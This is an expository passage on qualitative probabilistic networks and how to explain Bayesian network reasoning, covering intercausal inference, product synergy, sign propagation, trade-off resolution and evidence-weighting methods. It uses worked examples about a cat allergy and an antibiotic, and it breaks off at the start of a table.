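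### With the arrows, against them and between causes

Predictive inference follows an arrow from cause to effect. For example, if a cat becomes more probable, so does an allergy. Diagnostic inference goes from effect to cause, and for true-or-false variables it has the same sign as predictive inference along that arrow. By Bayes' rule, seeing paw marks multiplies the odds of a cat by the ratio of the probability of marks with a cat to their probability without one, and this ratio is at least 1 whenever the influence is positive. The two kinds of inference can be chained, so paw marks raise belief in a cat by diagnosis, which then raises belief in an allergy by prediction.

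Intercausal inference goes from one cause to another cause of the same effect. A dog has no bearing on whether there is a cat until there is some evidence about the paw marks. Once Harry has seen them, a dog is evidence against a cat. Multiplying signs would give the wrong answer, because dog to paw marks and paw marks to cat are both positive, which would make a dog evidence for a cat. The 1990 paper's main theoretical contribution is the exact condition that determines the sign of an intercausal inference.

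### The intercausal theorem

Suppose that A and B can both influence C, that they are otherwise independent, and that we have observed C to be true. Then A raises belief in B, or at least does not lower it, if and only if

P(c | a, b) × P(c | not-a, not-b) ≥ P(c | a, not-b) × P(c | not-a, b)

With ≤ the influence between the causes is negative, and with = it is zero.

The proof takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B when A and C are both true are

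P(b | a, c) / P(not-b | a, c) = [P(b) / P(not-b)] × [P(c | a, b) / P(c | a, not-b)]

The odds when A is false have the same form, with not-a in place of a. Because the causes are independent beforehand, the prior odds P(b) / P(not-b) are the same in both cases and cancel when we compare them. So A raises belief in B exactly when

P(c | a, b) / P(c | a, not-b) ≥ P(c | not-a, b) / P(c | not-a, not-b)

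and multiplying out gives the theorem. Each side of the last line measures how strongly the effect counts as evidence for B, on the left when A is present and on the right when it is absent. The prior probabilities have dropped out, so the direction of the influence does not depend on how common cats and dogs are. Its size does.

For the paw marks, the two products are 0.775 × 0.1 = 0.0775 and 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The first is smaller, so a dog lowers belief in a cat. If there is no dog, the marks are 5.5 times as probable with a cat as without one, but if there is a dog, they are only 1.4 times as probable. For the sneezing, the products are 0.99 × 0 = 0 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so an allergy lowers belief in a cold.

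Henrion and Druzdzel call the condition multiplicative synergy, and later work calls it product synergy. This synergy is negative for every noisy-OR. If p and q are the strengths of the two causes and u is the probability that nothing else produces the effect, the first product minus the second is −u × p × q, which can't be positive. For the paw marks, it is −0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.225. Observing any effect with a noisy-OR therefore leads to explaining away.

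Product synergy has to be worked out separately for each value of the effect. If Harry finds no marks on the furniture, the products use the probabilities of no marks. They are 0.225 × 0.9 and 0.45 × 0.45, and both equal 0.2025. Clean furniture makes a cat and a dog each less probable but creates no connection between them, which is also true of any noisy-OR.

### Causes that support each other

A positive product synergy reverses the pattern. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, smoke may come from a fire, which needs both flammable material and an ignition source, or from something else. Suppose, for illustration, that smoke has a probability of 0.9 when both conditions are present and 0.05 otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities of smoke with both conditions and with neither gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, while multiplying those for the two cases with only one condition gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.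 The first product is larger, so once smoke is observed, learning that one condition is present raises belief in the other. If the ignition source has a prior probability of 0.1, its probability after smoke is observed is 0.67 with flammable material present and still 0.1 without it. This result depends on smoke having other possible sources. If it could come only from a fire, seeing it would already prove that both conditions were present, and learning of one could not raise belief in the other.

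Wellman had earlier defined an additive synergy, with sums in place of products:

P(c | a, b) + P(c | not-a, not-b) ≥ P(c | a, not-b) + P(c | not-a, b)

Additive synergy describes how causes combine to produce an effect, by comparing the effect of adding A when B is present with the effect of adding it when B is absent. Wellman uses it to derive treatment rules, such as giving less digitalis to patients with high calcium. Product synergy describes how evidence for one cause changes belief in another once their effect is observed. Two causes can reinforce each other without being evidence for each other. For example, an effect might have a probability of 0.1 with neither cause, 0.3 with either alone and 0.6 with both. The probabilities for both and neither add up to 0.7, more than the 0.6 for the two single-cause cases, so the causes reinforce each other. But the corresponding products are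 0.06 and 0.09, so the causes still explain each other away when the effect is observed.

The converse error is rarer, because a positive product synergy implies a positive additive one when both causes make the effect more probable. Henrion and Druzdzel say that one positive influence is enough, but the implication can fail when the other is negative. For example, if the effect has probability 0.4 with neither cause, 0.8 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.41 with both, the product synergy is positive and the additive synergy is negative.

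### From barking to the cold

Harry has sneezed and seen the paw marks, and now a dog barks. Both observed effects are noisy-ORs, so the paw marks add a negative link between dog and cat, and the sneezing adds one between allergy and cold. The trace then runs along a single path. The table shows the beliefs the network computes before and after the barking.

| Step | Kind of inference | Sign | Belief before | Belief after |
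|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barking to dog | diagnostic | + | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Dog to cat | intercausal, through the paw marks | − | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Cat to allergy | predictive | + | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Allergy to cold | intercausal, through the sneezing | − | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Two negative signs and two positive ones multiply to a positive, so the barking raises belief in the cold.

The verbal trace starts with barking as evidence for a dog and continues, "Increased probability of dog helps explain paw marks, and so weakens evidence for cat." A less probable cat makes an allergy less probable, so the allergy explains less of the sneezing and a cold becomes more probable. The last sentence gives the overall direction. Each sentence picks up the variable that ended the previous one, so a reader has to follow only one change at a time.

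The trace is sound, since every belief in it moves in the direction that the sentences give. A reader can also use it to work out what would have happened if Harry had never looked at the furniture. Without the paw marks, there would be no link between the dog and the cat, so the sign between them would be 0, and so would the sign of the whole path. But the reader has to notice that the sentence about the dog depends on the marks, because the trace does not state this.

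The trace cannot show why belief in the cold ends at 0.45, because it leaves out the prior probability and, as Henrion and Druzdzel acknowledge, shows little about how large each change is.

### Networks with several paths

The 1990 method works only for singly connected networks of true-or-false variables, which excludes most networks in practical use. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, extended it to multiply connected ones. Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons, in *Propagation of Multiple Observations in QPNs Revisited*, set out the algorithm, which goes as follows:

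1. Give every variable the sign 0. For each effect observed earlier, link its causes with the sign of their product synergy.
2. Give the newly observed variable a + if it is true and a − if it is false.
3. Send a message from that variable to each neighbour that the finding can affect, given the evidence so far. The message is the variable's own sign multiplied by the sign of the arrow or link.
4. Add each message to the sign of the variable that receives it. If the sign changes, send messages from that variable in the same way.
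5. Stop when no sign changes any more.

A sign can change at most twice, from 0 to + or −, and from there to "?". The algorithm therefore always stops after at most two rounds of messages from each variable, and the number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of links. Druzdzel and Henrion describe its running time as polynomial. Computing the exact probabilities is NP-hard, so no polynomial method is known for it. When the program has already computed the probabilities, the algorithm's main advantage for explanation is that it keeps the graph intact and gives every variable a sign, so one run after the barking can answer questions about both the allergy and the cold.

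In Harry's network each variable receives only one message that matters, and the result is the same four-step trace. Now suppose that dogs could also set off Harry's allergy, which adds a second path. The barking makes a dog more probable, which raises belief in an allergy directly but also lowers it by making a cat less probable. The allergy variable receives both a + and a −, so its sign becomes "?", and it passes the "?" on to the cold. The "?" is correct given only the signs, because the direction of the change depends on how allergic Harry is to dogs, but it doesn't explain anything to the user.

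Some unknown signs are avoidable. A finding can create a link between two causes, and Renooij and colleagues found the literature unclear about whether that link should carry signs from the same finding. It should not, as Harry's first sneeze shows by raising belief in both a cold and an allergy. If the new negative link between them took effect at once, each would send the other a −, and both would end at "?". Renooij and colleagues prove that the direct effect of the observation determines the sign, so the program can ignore the new link until the next finding arrives.

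The order of the findings can also matter, as Renooij and colleagues show with a network about cancer of the oesophagus. In Harry's case, it matters when we ask how the paw marks and the barking together changed belief in the cold, which went from 0.52 to 0.45. If the program enters the marks first, the cold gets a − from the marks and then a + from the barking, and the sum is "?". If it enters the barking first, the barking has no effect on the cold, because nothing yet links the dog to the cat. The marks then give a −, because they are still evidence for a cat, though weaker now that the dog is certain. The sum is −, which is right. Renooij and colleagues adapt the algorithm so that it reaches the stronger answer in any order. It sends a finding's sign only along routes that the other new findings leave open, and it ignores the links between causes that those findings create.

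### Unobserved causes and unreliable reports

The 1990 theorem needs a correction when the effect has a further cause whose value is unknown. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give this example, where X is the further cause and the last row averages the two above it:

| Probability of C | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
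| X true | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| X false | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| X unknown, equally likely true or false | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With X true, the products are 0.594 and 0.64, and with X false they are 0 and 0.04. Product synergy is negative in both cases, so A and B explain each other away for anyone who knows X. For someone who does not know X, the products are 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the synergy is positive and A is evidence for B. It stays positive for any probability of X between about 0.13 and 0.85.

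This happens because the comparison multiplies two averages over X, which brings in pairs where X is true in one factor and false in the other. Checking each value of X separately misses those pairs. The corrected definition includes them. For every pair of values xᵢ and xⱼ, let

Dᵢⱼ = P(c | a, b, xᵢ) × P(c | not-a, not-b, xⱼ) − P(c | not-a, b, xᵢ) × P(c | a, not-b, xⱼ)

Product synergy is negative if the sum of P(xᵢ) × P(xⱼ) × Dᵢⱼ over all pairs is zero or less for every probability distribution over the values of X. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. It can be hard to check when a variable has many values, and they offer only rules of thumb for the general case. A noisy-OR always satisfies the condition, so the corrected definition doesn't change Harry's example. A program that generates explanations from arbitrary tables has to use the corrected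 definition. Otherwise, its explanations may state that one cause explains away another when, in the network, the first makes the second more likely.

The other gap in the 1990 theorem is that C may not have been observed at all. Imagine that Harry hasn't looked at the furniture and relies on the host, who is right about paw marks 80 per cent of the time whether or not there are any. What matters is the likelihood ratio λ, the probability of the report if C is true divided by its probability if C is false. Here λ is 4 if the host reports marks and 0.25 if the host denies them. Let M be the first product in the theorem minus the second, and S the corresponding difference between the sums in additive synergy. The sign of the influence between the causes is then the sign of

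(λ − 1) × (S + (λ − 1) × M)

When λ = 1, the report carries no information and the causes stay independent. When λ is just above 1, the report is weak evidence for the effect, and the additive synergy determines the sign of the dependence between the causes. As λ grows, M dominates and the result approaches that of observing the effect directly.

For a noisy-OR, S and M are equal and negative, so any evidence for the effect produces explaining away. If the host reports marks, a dog lowers belief in a cat, though by less than if Harry had seen them. If the host denies them, λ − 1 is negative and the sign is positive, so a dog slightly raises belief in a cat, even though clean furniture that Harry has inspected himself creates no link. This happens because a dog makes it more likely that the host overlooked some marks, which makes the denial weaker evidence against a cat. The denial multiplies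 the odds of a cat by 0.64 if there is no dog and by 0.71 if there is one.

When the two synergies differ in sign, the strength of the evidence can determine the direction of influence between the causes. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, S is 0.1 and M is −0.03. A doubtful report of the effect, with λ between 1 and about 4.3, makes each cause evidence for the other, while a more reliable report makes them explain each other away. Druzdzel and Henrion's theorem therefore gives a definite sign for favourable evidence only when the two synergies have the same sign.

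### Putting signs into words

*Qualitative Verbal Explanations in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Druzdzel, 1996) describes how to generate sentences about a network's structure, the interactions among its variables and its reasoning. The sentence patterns for structure and interactions go back to the 1990 program QIQ. They use adjectives for beliefs and adverbs for causal strengths, so a cold is "very unlikely" but "very commonly" causes sneezing. Other patterns name an effect's only cause or compare two beliefs, as in "Cold is slightly less likely than cat (0.08/0.10)". The noisy-OR assumption that causes work independently is expressed by saying that a cold does not affect an allergy's tendency to cause sneezing.

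Verbal probabilities can also make an explanation less faithful. Henrion and Druzdzel report that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon", and that "unlikely" may mean one probability for an allergy to an antibiotic and another for death in an operation. QIQ therefore lets users choose among several translations of numbers into phrases, or supply their own, and can print the number beside the phrase.

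Statements about independence are even easier to get wrong. Lacave and Díez give the example "Given sneezing, cold and allergy are independent." The opposite is true in this network, where cold and allergy are independent at first and become dependent once we know that Harry is sneezing. The mistake shows how natural the false sentence sounds, even to specialists, though a program that derives such sentences from the graph would not make it.

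To explain reasoning, a program needs a pattern for each kind of inference in each direction. The barking trace uses these, with X and Y as the variables at either end of a step and Z as the observed effect:

| Inference | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic | observing X is evidence for Y |
| Predictive | a less probable X makes Y less probable |
| Intercausal, X more probable | X helps to explain Z, so Z is weaker evidence for Y |
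| Intercausal, X less probable | X explains less of Z, so Y becomes more probable |

In a diagnostic step, the phrase "is evidence for" keeps readers from thinking that barking produces a dog. Naming the paw marks in the step to the cat keeps them from thinking that dogs drive cats away. But the intercausal patterns are correct only for negative product synergy. In the smoke example, flammable material makes the smoke stronger evidence for an ignition source, so the explanation would have to be that the material could have burned only if something lit it. The case where the host denies seeing marks needs another pattern, because the link between the dog and the cat then depends on the chance that the host is mistaken.

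### Explaining the update of one variable

All these sentences describe movement from one variable to the next. In *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, Sember and Zukerman (1989) instead explain why a single variable's probabilities changed as they did. They call this a micro explanation, as opposed to a macro explanation of a whole path or network. In a singly connected network, belief in a hypothesis is proportional to the product of its causal support, from the variable's parents, and its evidential support, from the variable's effects.

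Sember and Zukerman assume that readers expect belief in a hypothesis to rise when its causal support rises. For a true-or-false variable with fixed evidential support this is always so, and a single sentence explains the change. With three or more competing hypotheses it can fail, as in their main example:

| Hypothesis | Causal support before | Causal support after | Evidential support | Belief before | Belief after |
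|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.452 | 0.429 |
| b₂ | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| b₃ | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Belief in b₁ fell even though its support rose, because the evidence almost rules out b₃. That leaves b₁ competing only with b₂, whose support grew by over 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for b₁. When the evidence against b₃ is weaker, the program first explains what would happen without b₃, then adds b₃ back to show how it moderates the result. In one such case the two effects cancel and belief in b₁ stays at 0.16.

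When there are more than three hypotheses, the program sets a threshold of evidential support and ignores or postpones competitors that fall below it and have the opposite effect. Sember and Zukerman admit that the explanations leave out interactions that may affect the change. They say that users with diverse backgrounds in probability seem satisfied with the explanations, but they report no test.

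Unlike signs, this method can handle competing diagnoses. These have no natural order from low to high, so stochastic dominance does not apply to them unless the modeller turns each one into a separate true-or-false variable. The method also uses percentages, which give readers some idea of size. But it would be of little help to Harry, because it would attribute the fall in belief about the cat after the barking to a fall in evidential support. That explanation is correct but does not mention the dog.

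## Conflicting signs and explanations that weigh the paths

Qualitative belief propagation returns "?" whenever evidence reaches the target along two paths with opposite signs. Harry's network has no such pair of paths, but Renooij and van der Gaag (1999), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, show how easily one arises, with a small network about antibiotics. The drug can cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea. It can also disturb the bacteria in the patient's gut, and that causes diarrhoea too:

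antibiotic → infection → diarrhoea

antibiotic → gut upset → diarrhoea

The following probabilities are only illustrative. An infection has a probability of 0.2 with the drug and 0.7 without it, while gut upset has a probability of 0.5 with the drug and 0.1 without it. Diarrhoea is a noisy-OR of the two, with no leak. If s and t are the causal strengths of infection and gut upset, then for a patient who is known to have taken the drug, or not to have taken it,

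P(diarrhoea) = 1 − (1 − s × P(infection)) × (1 − t × P(gut upset))

| Strength of infection | Strength of gut upset | Diarrhoea with the drug | Diarrhoea without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The drug cuts the probability of diarrhoea by more than 40 per cent with the first pair of strengths and raises it by about 70 per cent with the second. Each arrow keeps the same sign in both cases, so no rule for combining signs could give the right direction in both.

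A correct "?" can mislead users about the calculation. They could easily take "unknown" to mean that the network cannot determine an answer, although it computes a definite one each time.

### How unknown signs spread

Once a variable has the sign "?", so does almost everything that depends on it. If diarrhoea can cause dehydration and dehydration can cause dizziness, the drug's effect on dehydration and dizziness is "?", even though no signs conflict along that part of the path. Further evidence doesn't resolve the ambiguity, even if it all points the same way, because adding a + to a "?" gives "?". Liu and Wellman (1998), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, note that one local conflict makes the relationship between any variable upstream of it and any variable downstream ambiguous.

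Unknown signs also travel backwards. Suppose half of all patients take the antibiotic, and a doctor who doesn't know whether this patient did so learns that the patient has diarrhoea. The finding raises belief in an infection directly. It also raises belief in gut upset, which makes it more likely that the patient took the drug, which in turn makes an infection less likely. The algorithm ends with a "?" on all three unobserved variables. The network computes:

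| | Before | After, with strengths 0.8 and 0.4 | After, with strengths 0.3 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Infection | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Gut upset | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The "?" is right even though belief in an infection rises in both cases, because with other strengths that belief could fall. If the infection had a strength of only 0.1 and gut upset kept its 0.9, diarrhoea would lower belief in an infection from 0.45 to 0.37, because it would then be a sign mostly of gut upset, and so of the drug.

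More evidence can remove a "?" as well. If the doctor knows that the patient took the antibiotic, the path through the drug is closed, and diarrhoea clearly raises belief in both of its causes. How useful a qualitative explanation is therefore depends on the findings already entered as well as on the network.

### Influences that change sign with context

A single arrow can also have a "?" sign. Suppose the antibiotic lowers the probability of an infection from 0.7 to 0.2 if the bacteria are susceptible, but raises it from 0.7 to 0.8 if they are resistant, because it kills their competitors. The arrow from the antibiotic to the infection then gets a "?", even if resistance is very rare.

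Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij (2003), in *Introducing Situational Influences in QPNs*, supplement such a "?" with a situational sign, which gives the direction of the influence in the current state of the network. If one strain in ten is resistant, the drug lowers the probability of an infection from 0.7 to 0.26, so the situational sign is −. It becomes + once the probability of resistance passes 0.83. A new finding, such as a laboratory result, can therefore make a situational sign out of date. In *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2003), they study when these signs persist as evidence arrives. They also point out that the ambiguity disappears once all the variables that cause it have been observed, which here means finding out whether the bacteria are resistant.

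Situational signs suit explanation well because a user usually asks about a particular patient. A program that already has the probability tables can also work out these signs on its own.

Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons (2002), in *Context-specific Sign-propagation in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, observe that ordinary signs describe whole variables and so cannot express influences that hold only for particular values. If the patient's infection is viral, for instance, an antibiotic has no effect on it. The path through the infection then has the sign 0, which leaves only the path through gut upset, so the drug makes diarrhoea more likely. With a single − for the arrow from drug to infection, the program would still report a conflict.

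Neither refinement helps with the original example, in which every arrow has a fixed sign and both paths are active. Resolving that conflict requires comparing the strengths of the two paths.

### Strong and weak signs

In *Refining reasoning in qualitative probabilistic networks* (Parsons, 1995), an influence is categorical if the cause makes the effect certain or impossible, whatever else is true. A categorical influence overrides any ordinary one that opposes it. Parsons's example is a mother who believes that illness inevitably leads to hospital, so her child's exercise makes no difference to her prediction. Two categorical influences cannot oppose each other, because the same entry in the probability table would have to be both 1 and 0. But few causes are so reliable, and neither path in the antibiotic network has a categorical influence. Parsons also suggests comparing influences by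 order of magnitude, for example by treating one as negligible next to another. This resolves more conflicts, but someone has to supply the comparisons.

Renooij and van der Gaag use two grades of strength, separated by a cut-off δ. An influence of A on B is strongly positive if

P(b | a, y) − P(b | not-a, y) ≥ δ for every y

where y again stands for the values of B's other parents. It is weakly positive if the difference lies between 0 and δ for every y. Negative influences have matching definitions.

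Since differences multiply along a path, two strong influences in a row have an effect of at least δ², and two weak ones have an effect of at most δ². A path of two strong influences therefore outweighs an opposing path of two weak ones. For longer paths, the program keeps track of the power of δ. A strong effect of at least δⁱ outweighs a weak one of at most δʲ if i is no larger than j, because a higher power of a number below 1 is smaller.

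In Renooij and van der Gaag's own version of the network, the drug lowers the probability of typhoid by 0.34. With a cut-off of 0.3, both arrows on the path through typhoid are strong and both on the other path are weak, so the drug makes diarrhoea less likely. For the illustrative probabilities, the sizes of the influences are as follows, with a range where the size depends on the other cause of diarrhoea:

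| Influence | With strengths 0.8 and 0.4 | With strengths 0.3 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug on infection | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Infection on diarrhoea | 0.48 to 0.8 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| Drug on gut upset | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gut upset on diarrhoea | 0.08 to 0.4 | 0.63 to 0.9 |

With the first pair of strengths, a cut-off of 0.45 makes the infection path strong and the other weak, and the method correctly concludes that the drug reduces diarrhoea. With the second pair, no cut-off works. Both arrows on the path through gut upset would have to be strong and both on the path through infection weak, but the drug changes the probability of infection more than that of gut upset. Two grades of strength are too coarse to show that the path through gut upset outweighs the other, although it contributes at least 0.4 × 0.63 = 0.25 and the infection path at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

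The method also loses much of its power when evidence travels from effect to cause. An influence has the same sign in both directions but not the same size. Averaged over whether there is a dog, a cat raises the probability of paw marks by 0.43, but paw marks raise the probability of a cat by only 0.25. Renooij and van der Gaag therefore treat the strength of a reversed influence as unknown unless an expert supplies it. This seriously limits the method's use for explanation, because users mostly observe effects and want to know their causes.

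### Locating the conflict

A program can also leave the conflict unresolved and tell the user what the answer depends on. Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues (2000) do this in *Zooming in on Trade-offs in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* by looking for the pivot, the variable where the conflict starts. The program first removes everything not on an active path from the finding to the target. Among the remaining variables marked "?", the pivot is the one closest to the finding whose sign, if known, would settle the target's sign.

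If we ask how the antibiotic affects dizziness, the pivot is diarrhoea. Dehydration and dizziness also have a "?", but only because they inherit it from diarrhoea. The program then compares the paths that meet at the pivot and gives a conditional answer. If the effect through infection is at least as strong as the effect through gut upset, the drug makes diarrhoea and dizziness less likely. Otherwise, it makes both more likely.

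In larger networks, the paths into the pivot may start from variables that are themselves marked "?". In that case, *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2000), a fuller account of the method, states the answer in terms of both the signs of those variables and the strengths of the paths. The program can repeat the analysis for each of these variables.

The conditional answer is a much better explanation than "?" because it identifies the two mechanisms and the comparison that decides between them. Renooij and colleagues stop there because they had in mind a modeller who has drawn the graph but not yet assessed the probabilities. Once the probability tables exist, a program could also compute and report which path is stronger.

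Liu and Wellman use numerical probabilities only where they need them. Their program removes a variable by summing over its values, recalculates the affected table, and repeats this until the sign is definite. In the antibiotic network, removing infection creates a direct negative arrow from the drug to diarrhoea, but the positive path through gut upset remains, so the program has to remove gut upset as well. Comparing 0.33 with 0.58 then gives the sign. The answer is right, but, as with Wellman's original method, the program has removed the variables that an explanation needs.

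### Weight of evidence

The other replies to the problem give up on signs alone and measure how much each finding or path contributes. Most of them build on the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good developed. For a hypothesis H and a finding e,

W(H : e) = log [P(e | H) / P(e | not-H)]

By Bayes' rule, this is exactly the amount that the finding adds to the logarithm of the odds of H:

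log posterior odds = log prior odds + W(H : e)

Positive weights support the hypothesis and negative ones count against it. Madigan, Mosurski and Almond (1997) used base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so a weight of 100 multiplies the odds by ten and a weight of 30 roughly doubles them. If half of all patients take the antibiotic, learning that a patient took it has a weight for diarrhoea of −23 with the first pair of strengths and +18 with the second. This number gives the direction and size that the "?" left out, but it does not show the two paths.

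When there are several findings, the program calculates the weight of each one given those before it. The weights then add up to the right total, but their division depends on the order, as Lacave and Díez point out. For Harry's cold:

| Order of the findings | Sneezing | Paw marks | Barking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | 110 | −48 | 35 | 97 |
| Sneezing, barking, paw marks | 110 | −13 | 0 | 97 |
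| Paw marks, barking, sneezing | 0 for paw marks, so 97 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

In the last row, the sneezing accounts for the whole total, because paw marks and barking have no bearing on a cold until Harry sneezes. A user who sees only one row could conclude that the barking is fairly strong evidence for a cold or no evidence at all, depending on the row.

The difficulty disappears if the findings are independent of each other once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones (1984) assumed a network with this simple structure, or a tree, and presented the weights as a balance sheet, with findings for a diagnosis on one side and findings against it on the other. The sheet is easy to read and is faithful as long as the assumption holds, which it doesn't in Harry's network.

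Madigan and colleagues also drew the weights on the network itself, to show how evidence weakens along a path. *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) describes the display as a chain of channels. The width of each channel shows how much evidence the next variable would receive if the previous one were known for certain, and a coloured band inside it shows how much actually arrives. Before Harry sneezes, paw marks have a weight of 57 in favour of an allergy. Seeing the cat itself would have a weight of 166, so the band for the paw marks would fill about a third of the channel. A user can see from this that it would be worth looking for the cat.

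This display needs a single path between each finding and the target. To apply it to other networks, Madigan and colleagues first merge variables until only one path is left. In the antibiotic network, infection and gut upset could become one variable with four values, such as "infection but no gut upset". The drawing would then have one band from the drug to diarrhoea, and the merged variable would hide the conflict.

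### Leaving out findings and cutting arrows

INSITE, a program that Suermondt described in a doctoral thesis in 1992, measures the importance of a finding by leaving it out. According to Šutovský's detailed account, the program compares the posterior probabilities of the target with and without the finding. The cost of omission is the cross-entropy between the two:

cost = Σ P(d | all findings) × log [P(d | all findings) / P(d | remaining findings)]

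where the sum runs over the values d of the target. The cost is zero if the omission changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. With natural logarithms, the costs for Harry's cold are:

| Findings left out | Probability of a cold | Cost of omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0 |
| Sneezing | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Barking | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Paw marks | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Paw marks and barking | 0.52 | 0.01 |

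Leaving out both the barking and the paw marks affects the result less than leaving out the barking alone, since the barking matters only because of the paw marks. If the program tested each finding separately and ignored effects below 0.05, it would report the sneezing and the barking but drop the paw marks. The user would read that a barking dog is evidence for a cold, without being told about the paw marks that connect the two.

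Suermondt knew that findings interact, and INSITE can examine every subset of them. On Harry's evidence, this would correctly identify the sneezing as the only finding that every adequate explanation must include. But the number of subsets doubles with each finding, so the program first estimates how long a full search would take and judges findings one by one if that is too long. It then checks that leaving out all the dropped findings together has little effect. In Harry's case, selecting sneezing and barking would pass that check, because it leaves out only the paw marks.

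INSITE also reports conflicts. All the evidence together raises the probability of a cold from 0.08 to 0.45, but the probability would be even higher without the paw marks, so the paw marks conflict with the result.

A subset of the evidence can give nearly the right probability for the target and still misrepresent the reasoning. Chajewska and Draper (1998) wanted a program to check the variables between the evidence and the target as well. With the sneezing alone, the probability of a cold is 0.52, fairly close to the final 0.45, but the probability of a dog is 0.10 instead of 1. An explanation built on the sneezing alone would therefore leave out the dog.

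After selecting findings, INSITE looks for the chains of variables that connect them to the target. It discards a chain if belief in some variable along it hardly changes, with an exception for observed effects that link two causes, like Harry's paw marks. Then it tests individual arrows by cutting them and recalculating. To cut the arrow from the antibiotic to infection, for example, we can give infection its average probability of 0.45 whether or not the patient takes the drug. If half of all patients take it, the probabilities of diarrhoea are:

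| Strengths | Before we know about the drug | With the drug | With the drug, arrow to infection cut | With the drug, arrow to gut upset cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

In the first row, cutting the arrow to infection turns the fall in diarrhoea into a rise, so that path is responsible for the result. Cutting the arrow to gut upset makes the fall larger, so that path works against the result. In the second row the roles are reversed. The "?" did not show these roles, but INSITE can, by highlighting the paths that agree with the result and shading those that conflict.

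The contributions don't sum to the total change, though. In the first row, the path through infection lowers the probability by 0.16 and the path through gut upset raises it by 0.07, which would make a net fall of 0.09, but the actual fall is 0.12. Cutting an arrow can also change the probability of the target before any evidence arrives, and if that change is large, the test is hard to interpret. In the example it is small, from 0.45 to 0.44.

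BANTER, a program by Haddawy and colleagues for teaching medical diagnosis, simplifies INSITE's method. It starts with no findings and adds the influential ones, whereas INSITE starts with all of them and removes those with little influence. BANTER measures a finding's impact by comparing the target's probability given that finding alone with the target's prior probability. Neither paw marks alone nor barking alone changes the probability of a cold, so this measure gives each an impact of zero and misses their joint effect. INSITE's one-by-one analysis keeps the barking but not the paw marks.

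BANTER ranks each chain by the smallest change in belief at any variable on it, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. This works for a single line of reasoning, but if two paths cancel out at some variable, its belief does not change. Every chain through that variable then appears to carry no evidence, and the user would not learn that two large effects had cancelled.

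Kyrimi and colleagues (2020) designed a more recent method for doctors, called incremental explanation. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, describe its main idea as sorting the important findings into those that support the change in the target and those that do not. In their example, from a small teaching network about lung disease, the patient has an abnormal X-ray but is not short of breath, and the probability that the patient does not have bronchitis rises from 55 to 80.7 per cent. The explanation lists the absence of breathlessness as the only significant finding in support, and none against.

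This is short and uses words a doctor would use anyway, but it has the same weakness as a balance sheet when findings interact. If we judged the findings by what happens when we leave them out, the sneezing and barking would go on one side of Harry's list and the paw marks on the other. The list wouldn't show that the barking counts only because of the paw marks.

### Arguments built from paths

An argument can show how findings work together, which a list can't, because one step of an argument may have several premises. Timmer and colleagues (2017) extract a support graph from the network, which connects the evidence to the target through a series of such steps, and turn it into arguments. In the antibiotic network, one step would lead from infection and gut upset together to diarrhoea. Keeping the premises together allows for any interaction between them. But Sevilla (2021) objects in *Finding,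 Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* that the method does not separate the effects of the premises within a step, so a reader would not learn that one of them makes diarrhoea less likely and the other more likely.

Sevilla's alternative, the factor argument, is a path or group of paths from the findings to the target, with a number that measures its effect. At each step, the program multiplies a probability table by the beliefs from the previous step, sums over every variable except the next one, and divides by the same sum computed from the table alone. The result is the factor by which the step multiplies the next variable's odds. The argument's strength is the logarithm of the factor at the target.

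The program then decides which paths to present together. If the factor for two paths combined is close to the product of their separate factors, it presents them as separate arguments, and otherwise as one. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate the second case with two fair coins and a variable C that is true only if both land heads. The odds of C start at 1 to 3. Learning that either coin landed heads triples the odds, so multiplying the factors for both coins would give odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. But two heads make C certain, so the program has to present the coins as one argument.

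The two paths in the antibiotic network are close to independent in this sense. If half of all patients take the drug, it multiplies the odds of diarrhoea as follows:

| Strengths | Through infection | Through gut upset | Product | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
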